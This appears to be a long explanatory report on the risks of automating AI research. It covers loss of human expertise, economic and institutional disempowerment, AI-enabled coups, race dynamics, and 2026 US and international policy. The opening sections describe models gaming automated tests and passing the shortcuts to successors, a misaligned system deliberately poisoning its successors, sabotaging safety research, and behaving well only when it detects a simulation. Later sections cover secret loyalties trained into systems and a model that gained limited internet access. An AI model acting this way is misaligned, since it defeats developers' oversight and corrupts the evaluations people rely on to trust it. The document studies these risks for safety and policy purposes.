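Chan and colleagues add that people could lose the expertise to find and fix faults, as well as the opportunity to do so. Researchers learn to recognize suspicious results partly by running experiments and finding their own mistakes. If AI systems do that work for several years, experienced researchers will forget details and newcomers may never learn them. A company could then still have the authority to correct its systems but have nobody who knew what to change.

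A fault could also pass from one generation of models to the next. For example, a model might learn to pass automatic tests without doing the work they are meant to measure. If it then writes the tests for its successor, those tests may accept the same shortcuts, and training will reinforce them. The successor then helps train and check the next model. This can happen without any system intending harm, but Chan and colleagues also consider a deliberate version, in which a misaligned system "poisons" the development of its successors. In either case, an off switch is little help until somebody discovers the fault.

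Misaligned AI is a particular risk in safety research, because developers would use the results to decide which systems to trust. UK AISI warns that misaligned behaviour there could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) test whether a model acting as a research assistant in a simulated AI company sabotages safety work. They also test whether the model can tell the simulation from real use, because one that can might behave well only in the simulation.

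Developers can make an inherited fault easier to find by keeping some human-written tests hidden from all research models, comparing each new system with older ones, and using models from other companies to review the work. They can also require human researchers to repeat a sample of the experiments. These checks take time, and a company that hopes to fit two years of research into two weeks has a strong incentive to skip them.

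## Whether people could keep economic control

Even if every machine did what its owner wanted and stopped when told to, most people could still lose economic control, which is their ability to earn, own and decide what the economy produces. Most people would own few of these machines or none.

### An hour's work for five pence

If a machine could do an hour of bookkeeping for 5p, and employers could rent as many machines as they wanted at that price, no employer would pay a person more than 5p for the same work. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn £100. A minimum wage wouldn't help, since employers would rent the machines instead.

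The machine's price has to include everything an employer needs to use its work. If the machine charges 5p for an hour's work and a person earning £18 an hour must spend ten minutes checking the result, the total cost is £3.05. A bookkeeper whose work needed no checking could charge that much for the same work. But on the tests that Epoch AI studied, the price of a given level of AI ability fell at least ninefold a year. At that rate, a machine that costs £18 an hour today would cost about 2.5p an hour after three years.

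Employers who want more human workers usually have to raise wages, because the number of people grows slowly. Developers can add artificial workers by running more copies of a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the total intellectual labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Labour shortages would therefore raise wages much less than they do now.

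Low wages would matter less if prices fell too. If everything the bookkeeper buys became a hundred times cheaper, her £100 would buy what £10,000 buys now. Prices could fall that far for software or legal advice, where almost all of the cost is labour. But food and housing also need land, and cheap labour doesn't create more of it.

### What comparative advantage rescues

Economists often answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, if a machine and a person can each write reports or cook meals, both could gain from trade even if the machine is better at both tasks.

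| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

In the time it takes each of them to cook a meal, the machine could write ten reports and the person only one. If the number of machines is limited, their owner is better off keeping them writing reports and buying meals from the person for, say, five reports each. She then gets five reports for an hour's work instead of the one she could have written, and the owner ends up with five more reports per meal than if a machine had cooked it.

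How much money she can earn depends on what a machine costs to rent. If chips are so scarce that a machine rents for £200 an hour, a machine-cooked meal costs £20, and she can charge up to £20 for hers. If chips are plentiful and the rent falls to 50p, the meal costs 5p, and an hour of her work is worth only 5p too. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking and still gains from trade, but she can't live on what she earns. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI rights for human safety* argues that scarce computing power is a poor basis for long-term hopes, because matching a human brain doesn't take very much energy and machines keep getting more efficient.

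Scarcity can also work against people when they need the scarce thing themselves. Suppose the cook needs a kitchen, and robots would pay £3 an hour to use it. If her hour's cooking sells for £2, nobody would let her use the kitchen even if she worked for nothing. The same could happen to an office worker who is only useful with an AI assistant, if compute is scarce and the chips that run the assistant could earn more running an artificial worker.

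Land matters even to people who don't work. Suppose a field grows enough food for ten people, and a power company offers £10,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. To keep it as a farm, the ten would have to pay at least £1,000 a year each, which is ten years' wages for the bookkeeper on 5p an hour.

Horses are the usual precedent. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, notes in Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* that most horses could not earn a subsistence wage once machines had replaced them. They could still pull carts, but their work was worth less than their upkeep. Hanson worries more about people losing access to things in fixed supply, such as houses with a sea view, if others become much richer.

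### When wages rise instead

Automation can raise wages when people remain necessary for part of the work. Suppose patients will pay £100 for a medical consultation that needs £50 of laboratory tests and an hour of a doctor's time. If machines cut the cost of the tests to 50p, patients could afford to pay the doctor £99.50 instead of £50. The Epoch AI economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accept this possibility in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation (Trammell and Patel, 2025). They write that if some important goods still need human labour, demand for that labour could soar and workers' share of total income could even rise.

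The doctor gets the full £99.50 only if few other people can do her job. If machines replace bookkeepers, drivers and programmers, many of those workers will look for work in the occupations that remain. Wages rise across the economy only if demand for the remaining human tasks grows faster than the number of people competing to do them.

Some buyers may prefer a person to a machine. People could still be interested in the Olympics even if a robot could outrun every human sprinter, and some patients may prefer a human nurse to a better machine. Trammell and Patel reply that most income could go to capital even if automation doesn't replace every job. It's enough for buyers to see machine-made alternatives as reasonably good substitutes, so that they don't keep shifting their spending to the human versions as the machine-made ones become plentiful.

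Even a tiny share of a very large economy could support good wages. Suppose wages now make up 60 per cent of income. If output grew a hundredfold while the population stayed the same, and only 1 per cent of that output went to human workers, the average wage would still rise by two-thirds. But some workers might get very little, because buyers who want human sport or music tend to spend most of their money on a few stars.

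### What the labour figures can tell us

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people, not laying more off. In industries that use AI heavily, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average.

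The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has partners with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

Edlich and Slok (2026) found a different pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations that used AI most, they found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on top earners. If AI were the main cause of the missing white-collar jobs, one might expect employment to fall in the occupations that use it most. The two studies cover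 different periods and groups of workers, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they leave the size of AI's effect on jobs very uncertain. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* also warns that standard statistics can struggle to capture work that new technologies create.

These figures cover AI that helps with parts of a job and still needs people for the rest, so they aren't evidence of what happens to wages when a machine can do the whole job, let alone do it better than anyone. The number of working horses in the United States kept growing for decades after the first railways, partly because horses carried goods to and from the trains. It collapsed after trucks and tractors took over that work as well. A forecast based only on data from the railway years would have been badly wrong.

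### Living on property

People don't need wages if they own enough. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, describes a world around 2100 in which AIs do practically all the work and people live on the proceeds of land and companies. Hanson defended a similar future in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compared it to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer and may not share the locals' values, but they can live comfortably if the locals obey the law and leave their savings alone. He therefore thought people should care more about sharing a good legal system with the machines than about giving them the right values.

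Retirees are usually easy to rob, so Hanson needed a reason for powerful machines to keep respecting their property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposed building contracts for retirement and inheritance deeply into ordinary law. If the machines used the same law to deal with one another, breaking their contracts with people could weaken the contracts they depended on themselves. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that seizing property is unattractive even when it's easy, because everyone fears being the next victim. He wants AIs to own property so that they too have something to lose.

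Opponents reply that powerful groups have often denied others the legal protections they kept for themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people did not respect the property rights of dodos, or even of people from other cultures. European settlers could take land from indigenous peoples without causing property law to collapse at home. Machines might likewise respect one another's property rights but not those of humans.

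The argument from trade weakens as machines improve. Suppose a powerful group could seize property worth £1,000 from people who also supply it with goods, but would then lose the trade. If the trade brings the group a profit of £100 a year, then at 5 per cent interest it is worth £2,000, so the group does better to leave the property alone. If machines can make the goods almost as cheaply, so that the trade brings only £10 a year, it is worth £200, and the group gains by seizing the property. Only the fear of setting a precedent would then protect the owners, and the group would have to expect that precedent to cost it at least £800.

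In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose trade as a way to avoid conflict with AIs that have aims of their own. They argue that under present law, people and AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts and hold property, they argue, both sides would profit from trade and would lose those profits in a conflict. Their argument is strongest while people still have something valuable to sell.

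Obedient machines would not seize anything for themselves, but their owners could order them to. A company or government with millions of these machines would face the same calculation about whether to take everyone else's property, and it would no longer need other people as workers.

### Inequality when capital replaces labour

Trammell and Patel assume that property rights hold, and ask who would end up with the property. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so inequality tends to grow until a war or some other shock reduces it. Their reason is that a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who could use them earned more.

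Most measurements support this. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* explains the economist Matthew Rognlie's objection that Piketty's argument requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above 1, but most studies find it is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates with a similar conclusion for the United States.

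Advanced robots would remove this correction, because a robot can use the hammer itself. Owners could then keep adding machines without running short of workers, and almost all income would go to whoever owned the machines. Trammell and Patel estimate how American households shared the ownership of public companies in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
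| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

So the average household in the top group owned 2,700 times as much stock as the average one in the bottom half. Poorer people hold much of their wealth in their homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would make an ordinary house much more valuable. Many AI companies have also stayed private, so small investors can't buy shares in them directly.

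They expect the gap to widen even after everything is automated. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 per cent a year on it. One reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other half, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year. After fifty years, the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. Today the poorer family could catch up through a well-paid job or a successful business, but neither would be possible if machines did all the work and founded all the companies.

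Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up. They have grown quickly by importing equipment for workers whose labour had been producing little. Trammell and Patel credit Anton Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz with observing that this stops working once the equipment no longer needs workers. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

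To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a global capital tax that rises with wealth. It would have to be global because investors could move their money between countries more easily than ever. An investor with equal holdings in two countries can make one twice as large as the other by redirecting new investment. This takes about a decade at a return of 5 per cent a year, but less than a year at 100 per cent.

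### The replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share of income could rise but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. For that to happen, machines would have to either substitute perfectly for people at everything or keep growing in number forever while still earning enough to attract investors. New models quickly make old ones obsolete, so a machine might lose 30 per cent of its value each year. If investors also wanted a 3 per cent return for waiting, machines would have to earn 33 per cent of their value a year, however many there already were. If they earned less, capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

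A return of 33 per cent is high by today's standards but would be easy to reach in an economy where robot factories could build copies of themselves within a year. Albrecht's other condition, that the return stay that high forever, is harder to meet because land or energy would eventually run short. His argument is a good reason to doubt the extreme outcome, but many people who own no property would still be much worse off if capital received 80 per cent of all income, unless total output had grown enough to make up for it.

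He also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers while they still had jobs. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means an investment must earn 10 per cent before tax. Companies would then build fewer machines, their workers would produce less, and wages would fall. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth but would accept the loss to keep ownership spread out. The two sides are partly talking about different periods, since a tax can't lower wages much after wages have almost disappeared.

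In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz thinks that both sides assume too much, including that people would still own the capital and that anyone would respect claims to whole galaxies. If AIs could own property, he expects them to end up owning nearly all of it, because they would invest better. Under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, he is less troubled by inequality than they are, because in a vastly richer world a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. If output per person grew a hundredfold, for example, 1 per cent of it would give each person an income equal to today's output per person. He would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies, provided that he could enjoy it in peace.

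### Steering technology and sharing the gains

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz study whether governments could influence the kind of technology that companies develop. They compare inventions that make workers more useful with inventions that replace them. The case for favouring the first kind depends on how well a country can share income by other means.

Suppose an invention that replaces workers adds £100 to owners' income and nothing to wages, while a tool that helps workers adds £60 to wages and £20 to owners' income. If the government can transfer money without waste, the replacement is better, because owners can give workers the same £60 and keep £40 instead of £20. But if half of every transfer is lost to administration and discouraged investment, owners would have to give up £120 to provide that £60, more than the £100 they gained. The tool is then better,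 although it adds less to total income. In this example, steering invention toward the tool is worthwhile when transfers waste more than a quarter of the money.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink. Past a certain point, keeping people useful costs more than it's worth, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they argued that governments could often compensate workers through taxes that did not discourage production. The standard example is a tax on land. If automation makes a site more valuable, its owner can't avoid the tax by producing less land or moving it abroad.

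Trammell and Patel doubt that steering could preserve the value of labour permanently. If wages kept rising with the economy, building machines to replace workers would eventually become profitable. They also doubt that land taxes could raise enough to limit inequality, since the tax can't exceed what natural resources earn. But if the economy had grown a hundredfold, a land tax that raised 5 per cent of output would bring in five times today's output, so it might abolish poverty even if it barely reduced inequality.

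### Rich but without bargaining power

Suppose a worker adds £300 a day to her employer's revenue and receives £200 in wages. If she leaves, her employer loses £100 a day until it can replace her, so she has some leverage to ask for more. Now suppose a machine does her job and the government taxes its owner to give her the same £200. Her income hasn't changed, but the owner would gain £200 a day if the payments stopped, and she can't put pressure on anyone by refusing to work. Mowshowitz describes transfers to people without such leverage as charity.

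Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, prefers to preserve jobs partly for this reason. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in areas such as caregiving and education, because plentiful jobs let workers turn down bad offers. But if the government pays for jobs that machines could do more cheaply, workers may have a choice of employers but still depend on the government to keep funding them.

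Ownership can give people more control than wages or transfers, depending on what they own. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property brings political power only when its owner is free to invest it as capital. A pension and a block of voting shares might pay the same amount each year, but only the shares would give their holder a say in what a company builds. Trammell and Patel therefore want to redistribute capital, since cash payments alone would leave control of production with a few owners.

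They also suggest that people without useful skills might still be able to demand a share, because power can come from being able to cause harm as well as from being needed for production. Jan Kulveit, whose objections Mowshowitz endorses, replies that people's capacity for effective violence would become negligible along with their share of capital. Even if the threat worked, a government that feared its citizens would have a strong reason to disarm them.

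*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a blog post by Beren, gives a historical example of people who kept money but lost power. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Within one or two centuries they were minor players almost everywhere, because the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built. A reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and others replied that this counts only the families who survived revolutions and land reform.

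Obedient machines would give people a better chance than the aristocrats had, because the aristocrats relied on managers and industrialists with their own interests. An owner whose AI adviser was loyal and as capable as any rival's could find the new industries and invest in them early. That would protect people who already had capital. People with only their labour to sell would need to get a share of the capital before their wages disappeared, while they could still bargain for one.

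## Whether humanity could keep steering its institutions and future

People have bargaining power in politics as well as at work, because no government can run a country without them. Civilisational control, their ability to steer their governments, institutions and common future, depends partly on that bargaining power. People could lose this control gradually, as institutions stop needing them, or suddenly, if a small group seized power. Rival companies and countries could also race one another into a future that none of them would have chosen.

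### Institutions that stop needing people

A government needs people to do its work, pay its taxes and obey its laws, so even leaders who don't care about their citizens have practical reasons to look after them. If spending £10 on a child's education later brought in £15 more in tax because she earned more, even a purely selfish ruler would build schools. If machines did all the work and the government lived on taxes from AI companies, the same £10 would bring in no extra tax.

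In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of control that AI could cause. In their account, it begins in the economy, where companies use AI first for labour and then for decisions about what to make, buy and invest in. People lose their wages and bargaining power, and eventually their say in what the economy is for.

Culture could change too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, accepts that successful ideas have always had to leave their followers able to work. A community that persuaded its members to stop farming would starve or lose out to its neighbours. If machines grew the food, the same community could survive and spread its beliefs. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and could exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

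Officials would rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Citizens could still vote, but a general strike would no longer stop the trains or the collection of taxes. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper that makes this argument, warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. As people get poorer, they have less influence over laws, and laws that favour AI-run companies make them poorer still. A state that uses AI to shape opinion also makes it harder for citizens to organise. This can happen without any machine seeking power or any single year looking like a crisis. If people's influence fell by 5 per cent a year, it would halve in about fourteen years. *Position* concludes that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this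 process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

Oil-rich countries are a partial test of how governments behave when they depend less on their citizens. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore outlast some of the incentives that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and army, and a fully automated state would not.

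### Whether honest advice would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power if AI systems were obedient and truthful. Income that no longer went to workers would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI might produce most culture, but people would still choose what to pay for, and they could copy those who were visibly doing well. The leaders of the most powerful countries and companies could ask an honest, superhuman AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to change course if it said yes. Because disempowerment would be gradual, people could also use AI to study it as it happened.

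The post's guess is that a future in which all people lose power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is somewhat reassuring for leaders such as presidents and chief executives, but not for anyone else, because an honest AI adviser could help a few owners keep control while everyone else lost it.

People might also notice the problem but be unable to reverse it. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 20 per cent a year. The other makes its AI wait for human approval and grows by 15 per cent. After twenty years the cautious group is sixteen times its original size but has only 30 per cent of the market. Its owners are rich, and they know why they are falling behind. A law requiring every company to wait for human approval would help,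 but only if the government still answered to the people who wanted the law and other countries passed similar ones.

The post also describes how its reply could fail. In a world with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their models, honest advice would still be available, but most customers might prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insisted on truthful AI would use less of it and become a shrinking minority.

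Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different objection that in the gradual scenarios every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people form movements, go on strike and change laws, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If depositors believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Fear of superhuman AI could similarly cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before any such machine exists.

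There are already signs of opposition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll in which American voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. But opposition is most effective while governments and employers still need the people who oppose them. If Jedlička is right, people are more likely to challenge gradual disempowerment, although the conflict could also do great damage.

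### Seizing power without many helpers

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how a small group could use AI to overcome this obstacle. If AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials, fewer people can refuse. Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is about 1 per cent. If machines that always obey replace fifteen of them, the chance rises to 33 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real commanders influence one another.

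The plotter could be a head of government who makes military AI loyal to him personally, or a company executive with sole access to a powerful model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider secret loyalties, which a developer could train into a system before the government buys it. Chan and colleagues add that people with privileged access could use AI to persuade key decision-makers.

Obedience makes an AI system easier to control but also more useful in a coup. One remedy is to build systems that refuse illegal orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI to follow the law, publish information about the systems they use, and give citizens access to AI that can detect and challenge unlawful acts. A system can refuse an order and still let people switch it off, so refusal doesn't have to mean losing control. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove the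 refusal, so the safeguard works only if no person or office can change the system alone.

Wider access to AI would make a coup harder, because the plotters' opponents would have capable AI too. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is modest at today's pace, but if the leading company's progress became ten times as fast and its followers' did not, it would make more than three years' worth of today's progress in four months. Opponents would also need enough chips to run roughly as many copies of their AI as the plotters.

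Wider access also gives more people the means to do harm. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both use AI at full speed, but in biology defenders are at a disadvantage because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Wider access makes restraint harder too, because more parties have to keep any agreement. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 90 per cent with two parties and 36 per cent with twenty.

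### When it pays to start first

Even two parties may fail to restrain themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer models two companies or countries that must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage of d to each side. If both start, the damage doubles. The first number in each cell is your result, and the second is your rival's.

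| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2d, 1 − 2d | 1 − d, −d |
| **You hold back** | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

Starting changes your own result by 1 − d, whatever your rival does. If d is 3/4, each side gains 1/4 by starting. But if both start, each loses 1/2, while both would have got 0 by holding back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If d is 3/2, starting leaves you worse off, so neither side starts.

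The damage might not add up this way. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Starting a second process would then add no danger, and each side would get 1 − d if both started. The next table compares this extreme case with the first.

| Damage from one process (d) | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
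| Less than 1/2 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| More than 1 | Neither starts | Both hold back or both start, depending on what each expects |

Conitzer illustrates the last cell with two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house. Neither neighbour would risk a candle if they lived there alone, but if one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy and suggests that people could reach it through habit. The neighbours might always have lit tiny candles, until one day the shops had only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead and expect one another to continue.

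The two kinds of race need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma with d = 3/4, a penalty above 1/4 for starting would make restraint the better choice. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be above 1/2.

In the flammable house, each side prefers that nobody starts, so it mainly needs reassurance that the other won't. If d is 3/2, you lose 1/2 by starting, whatever your rival does. If you hold back, you lose nothing when your rival does the same and 3/2 when it doesn't. So holding back is better if the chance that your rival starts is below one in three. If d were 10, holding back would be better at any chance below nine in ten, so the more damage both sides expect, the less trust they need in each other to hold back.

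Real rivals may disagree about d. A company that puts it at 1/4 will start regardless of what others do. In October 2026, Conitzer saw how much people's expectations differed when he took part in a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

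He thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a more powerful version of present AI, still mostly confined to computers. Others imagined machines that run factories and robots but reason in ways people can follow, or machines whose thinking people can't understand at all. He concludes that nobody understands the risks well enough to say the process is safe.

The model also leaves out the fear of domination. Suppose a party that holds back while its rival starts loses a further 1 because the rival can then dictate terms. Even if the damage adds up, a party now does better by following a rival that has started unless d is above 2, so restraint would be safe without trust only above 2 instead of above 1. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might attack first, or threaten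 to, in order to prevent this.

### How much time institutions have

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its abilities. They think AI will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will end in superintelligence. They expect the speed of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital with a better model, for example, still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Institutions would then have time to adapt, but people would still need to reform them. They call society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence.

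Conitzer quotes a similar point from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". But slow institutions also delay society's response. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a government would face forty years' worth of progress at today's pace during a four-year term.

The argument is most convincing where people must approve or adopt a technology before it has much effect, as in medicine, law and education. Chan and colleagues agree that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow even superhuman AI. The argument is least convincing inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it. Hackers also don't wait for institutions to adapt. But the case for reform holds whoever is right about speed, because a society that recovers well from shocks is better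 off whether the transition is fast or slow.

### Disclosure rules and voluntary promises

Existing binding rules mostly concern disclosure. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The public can learn from these documents how a company plans to manage risk, but they don't limit how fast it can develop AI. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting requirements either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what companies must measure.

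Chan and colleagues want governments to collect standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. Independent experts could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Governments could also limit how fast capabilities increase, prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and develop ways to check that companies and countries keep their agreements. The researchers warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

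The main American measures so far are voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order gave officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

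In September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

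The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In Conitzer's terms, the accord imposes no penalty that would solve a prisoner's dilemma. Trustworthy audits could still help in the flammable house if they showed each company that the others were holding back.

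### Bills that could limit the pace

Congress has been considering stronger measures, but none is law. In September, the three proposals before senators were John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. None had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

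Hashim and colleagues consider three newer proposals more serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What it requires | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes |
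| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No direct limits |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No direct limits |

The SAFE AI Act would let a government body require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they use to develop them. The body could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. No other measure proposed in Washington would act as directly on the feedback loop that I. J. Good described.

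The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to take effect. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If companies automated their research soon after the act passed, most of that acceleration could happen before the limits on pace applied.

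The act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act also had bipartisan support when its sponsors introduced the original version in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte, its Republican co-leader, has not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already need the government's goodwill, even though the June order gave officials no formal power to stop them.

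### Pauses and talks between leaders

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. His call did not legally bind anyone, including his own company.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can pause briefly without dropping out of the competition. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume, and an eleven-day pause is much easier to accept than one long enough for a rival to catch up.

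A longer pause would probably need an agreement between the United States and China. In September the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

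The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement. None of these statements is a binding treaty. The military promise covers only how armed forces use AI, so either country could keep it and still automate AI research as fast as it liked.
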